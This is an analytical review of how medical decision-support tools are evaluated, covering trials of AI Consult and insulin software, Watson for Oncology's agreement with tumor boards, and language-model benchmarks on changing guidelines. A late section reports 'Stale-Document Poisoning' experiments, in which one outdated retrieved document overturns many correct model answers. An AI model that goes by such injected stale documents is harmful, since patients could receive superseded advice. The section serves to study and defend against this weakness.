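The clearest improvement in the Kenyan trial was in the notes. Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the treatment plans (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34) and recorded diagnoses (1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) of officers with AI Consult. The university accordingly announced in its headline that the tool had "improved clinician decisions".

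The prescribing data don't support that headline. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI Consult group and 79% in the other group. The experts judged the decision to give or withhold antibiotics correct in 42% and 46% of these patients, respectively (adjusted odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). The groups also did not differ clearly in how often officers prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test, or started treatment in patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

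The trial could have missed a moderate improvement in these comparisons, because only 315 patients had a fever that qualified for the antibiotic analysis and only 59 received a malaria drug. In an analysis the researchers later added, antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents per patient lower with AI Consult, which may mean that officers chose cheaper drugs. Higher ratings for the written plans do not prove that patients received better treatment.

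The gap may be partly because the record system let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, which can improve the recorded plan without changing what the patient takes home. Officers also often disregarded some or all of the advice. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, they followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, although the experts considered about 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate.

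A tool can also score high on guideline concordance and still give dangerous advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 review of Penda's tool as it operated in 2024, physicians judged that the tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 1,455 of 1,469 records (99%). They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%). Only 14 records contained guidance that didn't match the guidelines, so at least 101 contained both guideline-concordant guidance and a harmful recommendation. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final notes.

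### The same plans, judged with and without the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes can look better without being better for the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and drafted a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic saw the same patient separately, provided the actual care, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

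The health workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the on-site physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was only 0.9 percentage points lower after the feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The feedback made missing medicines slightly less common, but it also led to more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful.

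Academic physicians also reviewed the care of 59 of these patients, using only their records. By their ratings, the feedback lowered the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same 59 patients showed a drop of 4 points, which could be due to chance.

The academics may have been right. Much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more treatment would work for them. The researchers picked the 59 partly because the plans had received extreme ratings, so the gap may be a different size for other patients.

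As a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia on patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a clinician had ordered the test. After the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer tests that came back negative for malaria, but more that came back negative for urinary infection and anemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

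The language model never affected anyone's treatment, so the study can't show how it would have changed patients' health. It does show that whether a system looks successful can depend on who judges it. The academic reviewers' judgments indicated a large improvement, while those of the on-site physicians indicated almost none.

### Computerized glucose control

Dilution is much less of a problem when software changes nearly every patient's treatment, as it did in two trials of insulin software in intensive care. The software targeted tight control of blood sugar, which guidelines had recommended before the NICE-SUGAR trial linked it to higher mortality.

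Supporters of tight control could still argue that the target was right but the execution was poor, and that a computer might keep blood sugar in range more safely.

A French trial, CGAO-REA (2014), tested this in 34 intensive care units. It randomized 2,684 patients to tight blood glucose control with software or to the unit's usual method, which had an upper limit of 180 milligrams per deciliter. The software's target range was 80 to 110, and it showed nurses how much insulin to give and when to measure again. Nurses followed 85% of its insulin recommendations.

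Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, reported TGC-Fast, a larger trial of 9,230 patients that used a different program. The tight-control group had the same target of 80 to 110, while the other group received insulin only when blood sugar rose above 215. Neither group received intravenous feeding in the first week, unlike patients in the original Leuven trial.

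| Trial | Deaths within 90 days: tight control / looser control | Severe low blood sugar: tight control / looser control |
|---|---|---|
| CGAO-REA | 32.3% / 34.1% | 13.2% / 6.2% |
| TGC-Fast | 10.5% / 10.1% | 1.0% / 0.7% |

In CGAO-REA, tight control caused about one extra case of severe low blood sugar for every 14 patients, without a clear effect on survival. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an interim analysis suggested that they would need 10,606 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The trial also changed the target and introduced the software at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed to the low blood sugar.

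Low blood sugar in these patients is worrying, but its contribution to deaths is hard to measure. *Severe and multiple hypoglycemic episodes are associated with increased risk of death*, a later analysis of the French trial, found that 54% of patients who had a severe episode died within 90 days, compared with 28% of those whose blood sugar never fell too low. The association remained after adjustment for severity of illness on admission, but patients who deteriorate later may be more prone to both low blood sugar and death.

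The software in TGC-Fast largely solved the safety problem. It brought median morning blood sugar down to 107, compared with 140 in the other group, and severe low blood sugar was rare in both groups. But patients on tight control left intensive care no sooner (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04) and were no more likely to survive. By the standard formula, the mortality figures rule out a reduction in mortality of more than about 0.8 percentage points. Tight control may still have had some benefit, as there were hints of less kidney and liver damage.

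*Is intensive glucose control bad for critically ill patients?*, a 2020 analysis that pooled trials with and without software, also found no difference in 90-day mortality (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.13). A developer who scored insulin software only on how well it kept patients within the old guideline's glucose range would still have rated the TGC-Fast program a success.

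## A deployed case: Watson for Oncology and agreement with tumor boards

The insulin programs went through trials that counted deaths, but IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, without any such trial. The main evidence of Watson's quality was its agreement with tumor boards, the hospital panels of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists who decide how to treat individual patients.

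### How the system worked

Hospital staff entered details such as a patient's age, cancer stage, test results and earlier treatment. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into three color-coded groups ("recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended") and listed published studies in support.

The advice came from a couple of dozen doctors at IBM's partner, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, rather than from those studies, according to STAT's 2017 investigation *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The doctors taught the system what to recommend for each kind of patient. STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer, in which the doctors had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and a colleague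 complained about the lack of evidence, but they still had to assign the colors.

The trainers followed good evidence where it existed. Elsewhere they relied on experience, which Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called "the next best thing to prospective randomized trials". The training did not use data on whether Sloan Kettering's own patients survived. Watson's target was therefore the consensus of experts at one hospital.

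Watson was also hard to keep current. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, told STAT that a single conference presentation had changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, whereas updating Watson meant adding new literature and cases.

### Why IBM relied on agreement

Neither American nor South Korean regulators required a clinical trial before IBM sold the system, and by 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it. A South Korean researcher told STAT that a trial would have been too risky for IBM because a marginal result would have hurt sales. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, argued that a trial was unnecessary because nobody runs randomized trials of parachutes. Parachutes are a poor comparison for cancer medicine, where Haslam and colleagues found that 13% of trials of established practices ended in a reversal.

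An agreement study is much cheaper than a study of patient outcomes because researchers can enter old cases into the system and compare its advice with what the doctors chose, without waiting to see how patients fare. IBM used the results of such studies in its marketing.

### The Manipal study

The best-known study comes from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, which had adopted Watson. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's advice with the tumor board's for 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. Four of the eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

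The board made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson assessed all the cases in 2016. To allow for new drugs and guidelines, the researchers had the board review the cases of disagreement a second time, blinded. The 93% agreement rate was calculated after that review. Coiera (2018) pointed out in a *Journal Review* blog post that agreement with the board's original decisions was only 73%.

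These percentages imply that Watson and the board first agreed on about 466 cases and disagreed on 172. After the review they agreed on about 593, so in roughly 127 cases, a fifth of all the patients in the study, the board must have switched to a treatment that Watson rated acceptable. Some of these changes were probably overdue updates, but others may have occurred because experts don't always give the same answer when they see a case twice.

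The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the board did not reconsider the cases on which it had agreed with Watson. As Coiera noted, the review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the board had reconsidered those 466 cases and moved away from Watson's advice in a tenth of them, final agreement would have been about 86%.

Both rates also count a case as agreement if the board's choice was in either Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" group, so a system can raise its score by listing more treatments. Watson's "recommended" group included the board's original choice in 46% of cases. After the review, the figure was 62%, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review by Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026).

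Some accounts of the study give 90% instead of the journal's final figure of 93%. The 90% comes from a conference in December 2016. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* reported it alongside agreement of nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Rates of 80% and 45% can't average 90%, but they would average 73% if a fifth of the cancers had spread. The conference results therefore seem to have combined an overall figure from after the review with subgroup figures from before it.

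Coiera also objected that the study left out several rarer types of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them. Another objection was that two oncology fellows read the records and entered the data by hand, so their work may account for part of the system's performance.

### Copenhagen and Korea

*Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes a 2017 pilot with much less favorable results at Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital. Watson's advice matched Danish practice in about a third of the 31 test cases, was somewhat similar in another third and was completely different in the rest. One doctor called the advice in that last third "seriously flawed", and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

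Korean hospitals reported agreement of about 40%, but this counts only Watson's first choices, so it can't be compared directly with Manipal's 93%. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) studied advanced stomach cancer, and *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) studied bowel cancer at the same hospital. The table compares the studies on the same basis and adds a larger Korean study of bowel cancer from Wu and colleagues' review.

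| Study | Patients | Agreement with "recommended" only | Agreement including "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, original decisions | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Manipal, after the second review | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Copenhagen | 31 | About a third | About two thirds, if partial matches count |
| Korea, stomach cancer | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Korea, bowel cancer | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Korea, bowel cancer (larger study) | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |

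The Korean rates of agreement with Watson's first choices are close to Manipal's original 46%. Copenhagen's rate is lower, but it is based on only 31 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 51%.

### What the disagreements were about

Many of the disagreements reflected local practice, insurance coverage or patients' wishes more than the quality of anyone's judgment. In Choi and colleagues' study, the board and Watson differed on the first-choice treatment for 38 patients. For 19 of them, the board chose S-1, a chemotherapy pill routine in Korea but not in the United States. Other patients wanted to join a clinical trial or turned down a drug that Korean national insurance did not cover.

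S-1 had an even larger effect in China. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 54.5% agreement on 235 patients with stomach cancer. In 55 of the 107 disagreements, the patient had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, a combination that Watson did not offer. Adding it to Watson's list would have raised agreement to 77.9% without changing any patient's treatment.

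The larger Korean study shows that insurance coverage alone can change the agreement rate. Agreement on metastatic bowel cancer was 64.2% until Korean insurance began to pay for biologic drugs. Doctors then started prescribing them, Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy over them, and agreement fell to 20.3%.

The Danish doctors objected on more principled grounds. They told Tupasela and Di Nucci that Watson followed American guidelines and gave too much weight to American studies, some of which European doctors disregard. They trusted Nordic research more, partly because Nordic cancer registries cover the whole population. Complete registries make results more representative, but they don't remove confounding by indication, so the Danish preference isn't automatically better.

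Doctors can also disagree while following the same guideline. In Kim and colleagues' bowel cancer study, 97.1% of the board's choices and 88.4% of Watson's were consistent with the main American guideline, yet their first choices matched in fewer than half of cases. The guideline lists several acceptable regimens, and Watson ranked them differently from the Korean board. The same advice can therefore score well on guideline-concordance and poorly on agreement with experts.

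### The argument against agreement as evidence

Tupasela and Di Nucci set out four hypothetical scenarios and argue that agreement is poor evidence of quality because it doesn't measure what happens to patients.

| | The doctors' choice is the best available | The doctors' choice is not the best available |
|---|---|---|
| Watson agrees | Patients do well, but Watson has added nothing | Patients do badly, and both the doctors and IBM feel reassured |
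| Watson disagrees | Following Watson harms patients | Following Watson helps patients, if its advice is better |

An agreement study shows whether the system and the tumor board agreed (the row), but developers and hospitals need to know whether the recommended treatment was right (the column). The top right cell, where the two agree on the wrong treatment, is the most worrying for anyone who uses expert consensus as a target. A system could have scored high on agreement for years by recommending cancer treatments that trials later reversed.

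Disagreement is as hard to interpret as agreement. At Manipal, agreement fell sharply among older patients. The board may have sensibly spared frail patients aggressive chemotherapy, or undertreated patients because of their age. Sometimes Watson's recommendation and the doctors' choice are both reasonable. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) studied a hospital in Bangkok. Where both options were acceptable but one seemed preferable, Watson's was favored in 18 cases and the hospital's in 14.

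Agreement with a tumor board also partly reflects how similarly two hospitals treat patients. Because Sloan Kettering doctors trained Watson, a high score in Bengaluru may mostly show that oncologists there treat breast cancer much as their colleagues in New York do. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, an American study, offers a small hint of this. One of its three breast cancer experts had worked at Sloan Kettering, and her choices matched Watson's recommendations most often (84%, compared with 75%), although the difference could be due to chance.

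Even if a hospital knew exactly who was right, Coiera points out, it would also need to know how often doctors change their minds after seeing Watson's advice, and how often patients benefit when they do. In one Florida case that STAT's reporters followed, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen.

Tupasela and Di Nucci prefer evidence from population studies and following patients over time, and they want IBM to disclose how Watson ranks studies. Disclosure would help less than they suggest if STAT is right that the rankings came from the trainers' preferences rather than the literature.

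### The best defense of agreement

Agreement does limit how much worse than the board a system can be. If Watson and the board choose the same treatment for a patient, they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracy can therefore differ only because of the cases on which they disagree:

difference in accuracy ≤ share of cases with disagreement

If Watson's first choice had matched the board's in 93% of cases, its accuracy could have differed from the board's by at most 7 percentage points in either direction. Such high agreement would reassure a hospital that trusts its board, but it would also leave little room for the system to improve care. At Manipal, first choices actually matched in 62% of cases, which allows a gap of up to 38 points either way. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although one fatal recommendation matters more than several slightly inferior ones.

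Low agreement can be a warning. From 31 cases, the Copenhagen doctors learned that Watson did not suit their hospital, even if they could not prove that its advice was worse. In a Korean study of 95 patients with breast cancer, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018, *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*) found only 23.2% agreement when Watson had no gene test results. Without those results, Watson could not identify the patients who did not need chemotherapy, a serious fault that was easy to find by comparing its advice with the doctors'.

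The case for Watson is strongest where there is no tumor board. STAT describes a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Without Watson, their patients would have depended on generalists with little or no cancer training, so advice that resembled Sloan Kettering's could have been a large improvement even if it was sometimes wrong.

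Some indirect evidence supports this. In the American study, blood cancer specialists chose breast cancer treatments that agreed with Watson's in 60.7% of cases without its advice and 88.5% with it, according to Wu and colleagues. Breast cancer experts' agreement stayed at 80.8%. The blood cancer specialists may have learned what an expert would do or deferred to the computer. Deference is riskier in a hospital with no specialist to notice a bad recommendation, and American advice is of limited use where patients can't get the drugs it recommends.

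### Studies that looked at survival

A few studies did compare survival, and their results seem to favor Watson. In Tian and colleagues' study, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for death was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.63). *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and a study of 250 patients with bowel cancer in Shanghai also found better survival among patients whose treatment matched.

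The researchers looked back at patients whom tumor boards had already treated and checked whose treatment matched Watson's recommendation, so none of these studies tested the effect of using Watson. In Tian and colleagues' study, Watson and the board agreed more often in early disease, on 77% of stage I patients but only 48% of stage IV patients. The researchers adjusted for stage, tumor type and one genetic marker, but not for age, other illnesses or general fitness.

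The size of the apparent benefit is another reason for doubt. About half of the patients whose treatment did not match Watson's recommendations had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as a reasonable alternative to a combination Watson did offer. If the two work about equally well, the choice between them can't explain much of a 63% reduction in the hazard of death, and differences between the patients probably explain more.

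All 26 Watson studies in Wu and colleagues' review were observational. The review included only studies that measured agreement or predictive accuracy, so it could have missed a trial that measured only survival. Still, Wu and colleagues call for larger prospective studies that include patient outcomes.

IBM left most of this business in 2022, when it sold the data and analytics part of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Researchers still use agreement with tumor boards as a measure of quality, and 15 of the 59 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed applied it to language models.

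## Benchmark tests: how language models follow guidelines and handle revised ones

Comparing a language model with a tumor board takes a lot of clinicians' time, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or marking scheme that a program can apply. In medicine, the key usually comes from guidelines or physicians' judgment. Both change, and a benchmark's score doesn't show whether the key was right.

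### What earns a point

Tan and colleagues built the CPGBench test from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guideline documents, which were issued in nine countries and regions and by two international organizations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation that applied it correctly. The researchers removed the reply that applied the recommendation and had the model under test write its own. Another language model scored the new reply on whether it followed the recommendation. In a separate task, the tested model had to identify the recommendation in a conversation and name the guideline it came from.

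GPT-5 did best of the eight models, following 63.2% of the recommendations, and the weakest followed 21.8%. All eight were better at spotting recommendations (71.1% to 89.6%) than at following them. They were worst at naming the source, and even GPT-5 named it for only 29.7%. Doctors need to know which document the advice came from to check whether it is still current.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably score higher. The answer key is a more lasting problem. Tan and colleagues kept only guidelines published since 2015, to reflect up-to-date practice, but cardiology panels typically revise a guideline after about six years. Some of the older guidelines may since have been replaced, and a model that gives the newer advice could be marked wrong.

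Researchers ran a similar test on British guidance, with 201 scenarios based on 43 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). They told 17 models to prescribe strictly according to the guideline. They graded the answers with an F1 score, which falls when a model leaves out a recommended drug or adds one the guideline doesn't recommend. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 73.0%, compared with 45.7% for the best model from 2023. Models did worse on patients with several conditions, and even the best ones occasionally suggested dangerous treatments.

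OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics instead of guideline text. Physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations and gave each criterion positive or negative points. A language model checks each response against the criteria, and the score is the share of available points the response earns. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply wherever several physicians agreed they fit. These mostly concern conduct that trials are unlikely to reverse, such as sending someone with emergency symptoms to hospital, whereas a criterion that names a drug is more likely to go out of date.

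A later version, HealthBench Professional, uses real chats with clinicians. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for nine large models. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.538 out of 1, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.509) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.503).

Benchmark cases are usually tidier than hospital records. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked nine older models to choose between surgery and a catheter procedure for 80 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. When the models read the original medical reports, their agreement with the hospital's heart team was at most 0.22 (1 is perfect). The best model reached 0.63 when the researchers supplied written summaries and guideline text. The researchers asked the models to pick the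 most guideline-concordant treatment but scored them on agreement with the heart team, which treats guideline-concordance and expert consensus as the same target.

### An answer key that expired

Huang and colleagues also found a benchmark that had started to mark up-to-date answers wrong. MedGUIDE, published in 2025, tests models on American cancer guidelines. When experts checked its questions against the latest guidelines, 92.2% of the answers on liver cancer were still correct, but only 43.8% of those on the most common type of lung cancer were. The lung cancer guideline changes four to six times a year.

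The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines. With the best of four training formats, its MedGUIDE score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer. The other three formats also lowered the lung cancer score. A hospital that chose between the original and retrained models by their lung cancer scores would have picked the original, which had older knowledge.

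GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on the lung cancer questions, though only 43.8% of them were still valid. Even if it got all of those right, it must have earned points on at least 38% of the questions for answers that no longer match the guideline. Some of those questions may not have offered a current answer to choose. Either way, the high score is little evidence that the model is up to date.

### Questions whose answers have changed

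*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) set out to test language models for outdated medical knowledge. It used reviews from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews and updates many of them as new trials appear. Its dataset, MedChangeQA, contains 512 questions on which the reviewers' conclusion had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and the 2019 update concluded that they may. Eight models had to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

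The models gave the outdated answer to between 32% and 41% of the questions. Vladika and colleagues take this as a sign of outdated knowledge, but random guessing among the three labels would give the outdated answer a third of the time. A cautious model can also seem outdated. One that always answered "not enough information" would match the old conclusions 46% of the time and the new ones 31%, because that was the old answer to 237 questions and is the new answer to 160.

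The evidence on why models might lag is more persuasive. One of the models, OLMo 2, has public training text, and the titles of older reviews appear in it more often than those of newer ones. Older findings have had longer to spread across websites and later papers, so they appear more often in training text.

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriftMedQA, later renamed ConflictMedQA, a benchmark built from 195 recommendations on HIV and diabetes. The researchers invented an "outdated" version of each recommendation, for instance by changing an age limit or a drug. A language model then wrote 11 patient scenarios for each original and each altered version, 4,290 in total, and seven models had to endorse or reject the advice.

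GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the invented "outdated" versions. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. A model that endorsed everything would score 100% and 0%, so much of this pattern may come from a tendency to agree. Because the researchers made up the outdated versions, the models are unlikely to have learned many of them from old guidelines.

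Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used real revisions instead. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from successive editions of guidelines. The options for each question included the current recommendation, the outdated one and two wrong answers. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines rather than dropping at the date a model's training data ended, which fits the idea that models learn best what people have written about most.

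### ChronoEvo: recognizing a revision and applying it

A model that doesn't know about a revision can be given the new text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that is enough. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revised recommendations from 308 pairs of guideline editions. GPT-5 extracted the changes and, in a separate step, checked them against both editions.

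In the main test, each of 14 models received the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognized the revision, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the revision, meaning that it included every clinically relevant consequence.

Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults with a condition and now recommends it only for those under 70 with healthy kidneys. An answer that mentions the age limit but not the kidney requirement recognizes the revision without fully incorporating it, and would give the wrong advice for a 50-year-old with kidney disease.

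| Model | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it | Gap between recognition and full incorporation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 |

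GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14 models. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but their gaps were hardly smaller. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, had a larger gap than several general models.

The gap overstates the danger, because an incomplete answer can still be clinically correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically correct 13.7 percentage points more often than it was complete, so most of its incomplete answers were acceptable in what they included. But it was wrong on 8.4% of revisions even when the prompt contained the correct text.

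Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 92.3% recognized the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong. GPT-5 had rated 57.3% of the same answers as complete, so the figures in the table may be a little high.

Zeng and colleagues broke the results down by type of revision only for Qwen3-4B, a small model that left outdated advice in 5.9% of its answers overall. The rate was highest when a panel had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%), widened the group of patients it applied to (10.6%) or narrowed that group (9.2%). It was 3.0% when the panel had added something new. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for text length and the years between editions.

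This pattern is awkward for guideline-concordance because panels soften their advice much more often than they reverse it, as Neuman and colleagues found in cardiology. A downgrade changes only how firmly the panel recommends an action, so models and doctors can easily miss it.

Only 75 of the 1,709 revisions were removals, the type that most resembles a medical reversal. Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 72.0% of them, the highest rate of any type, compared with 41.1% of replacements. Other differences between types could be due to chance. Removals seem to be among the easier changes for the model to apply once a panel has made them and the model has the new text.

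### How a search can favor the older practice

In practice, someone or something first has to find the right guideline text. Many clinical tools search for it when they receive a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Behind the Magic*, a 2026 essay in Sensible Medicine, the student Alex Knapp explains why this method can go wrong after a medical practice is reversed.

The search software usually converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. This finds documents on the right topic, whether or not they are correct. A question about whether stents prolong life in stable angina can retrieve a paper concluding that they do as easily as one concluding that they don't. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example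 of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit, so similarity doesn't show which one is in force.

If similarity doesn't separate old papers from new ones, the system will tend to retrieve more of whichever kind is more common. Knapp's example is the period just after the COURAGE trial, when papers supporting stents for stable angina still outnumbered those against. Suppose a database holds 40 papers in favor of a practice and 4 against it, all equally similar to the question, and the system retrieves five at random. The chance that all five favor the old practice is about 61%. In that case, nothing in the retrieved papers would show the model that anything had changed.

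When the search does return both sides, the model may blend them into one answer instead of telling the doctor that they conflict. Knapp cites *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that accuracy drops by up to 20% when documents contradict each other. The study compared five models' answers to questions about medicines with official Australian leaflets. The 20% is a relative fall in word overlap with the leaflet, from 0.163 to 0.131, for the worst-affected model. Overlap doesn't directly measure accuracy, because a correct answer can use different words from the leaflet. The paper also gives an average fall of 18.2%, but the scores in its table work out at about 12%.

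Even that comparison mixes the effects of contradiction and relevance. It compares the documents most similar to the question with those that contradicted each other most, which were probably also less relevant. Javadi and colleagues also tried the documents that contradicted each other least. Word overlap was only about 4% lower on average with the most contradictory set than with the least contradictory one.

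There is better evidence that outdated documents do harm. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, 87 of them medical. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then added one genuine but outdated document. When the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document, it overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, it overturned 66% and 75%.

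Outdated documents also mislead stronger models. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use what they retrieve, but they are much worse at judging whether it still applies.

Commercial tools may search more carefully than this. A reader of Knapp's essay asked OpenEvidence, a popular tool for doctors, about it and posted the reply. According to that reply, the system gives weight to study design, recency and guidelines from major societies, though a chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence. If the description is accurate, putting guidelines first would keep many old papers from outweighing a new trial, but the tool would still be as slow to change its advice as the guideline panels are.

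### What the tested remedies gained

Knapp proposes ranking documents by date and quality of evidence, but didn't test it. Other researchers have tested several remedies.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the top PubMed abstract to the prompt | Vladika and colleagues | F1 score on changed questions up by 3 to 16 points |
| Give GPT-5 search tools | Guan and colleagues | Accuracy on current guidance up 5.6 points with one tool, down 3.2 with another |
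| Rank newer documents higher | Ahmed and colleagues | 4.6 to 10.0 points fewer correct answers overturned |
| State when the old advice stopped applying | Ahmed and colleagues | Two large models switched to the new answer in 47 to 50 of 50 cases |
| Retrieval plus training on pairs of right and wrong advice | Wu, Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B endorsed both versions in 26% of pairs, down from 45% |
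| Tell the model to put the new evidence first | Zeng and colleagues | Outdated advice down from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers; no clear change in full incorporation |
| Retrain on current guidelines | Huang and colleagues | Accuracy on cancer staging up from 57.6% to 64.8% |

The clearest success came from telling the models when the old advice expired. Showing them publication dates alone made little difference in the same experiment. But stating an expiry date works only if someone supplies one. The recommendation to give beta-blockers before surgery had none between the POISE trial in 2008 and the revised European guideline in 2014, so this method would not have helped patients who had surgery in those years.

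Ranking by date has a similar limit. It helped only when the dates were accurate, and newer evidence isn't always better. The beta-blocker trials REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK were presented at the same congress with conflicting results, so ranking them by date couldn't have resolved the conflict.

The gain that Wu, Xu and colleagues report comes partly from their design. Their database held only the 195 correct recommendations, and they trained the models on the same 195 pairs until the models got every one right. This shows that a model can learn a known list of corrections. Retrieval alone made Llama-3-8B worse, so that it endorsed both versions in 70% of pairs, up from 45%.

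Remedies can also damage a model's other abilities. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B retrieved documents, its accuracy on cancer staging rose by 2 points, but its HealthBench Professional score fell from 0.247 to 0.177. Two methods that edit facts inside the model cut that score to below 0.1. Retraining the model on questions that involved matching several patients to a shared list of answers raised the score slightly, to 0.263.

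### Right too early

All of these tests use the newest guideline text as the correct answer. If a model gave good reasons to doubt a practice before its reversal, its answer would be marked wrong until the panel revised the guideline.

Suppose that a guideline makes 100 recommendations and that the panel will reverse five of them in the next edition. A model whose answers match all 100 scores 100% today and 95% against the next edition. Another model's answers contradict six, including four of the five to be reversed. It scores 94% today and 97% against the next edition, so choosing by today's scores would favor the model that matches the next edition less closely.

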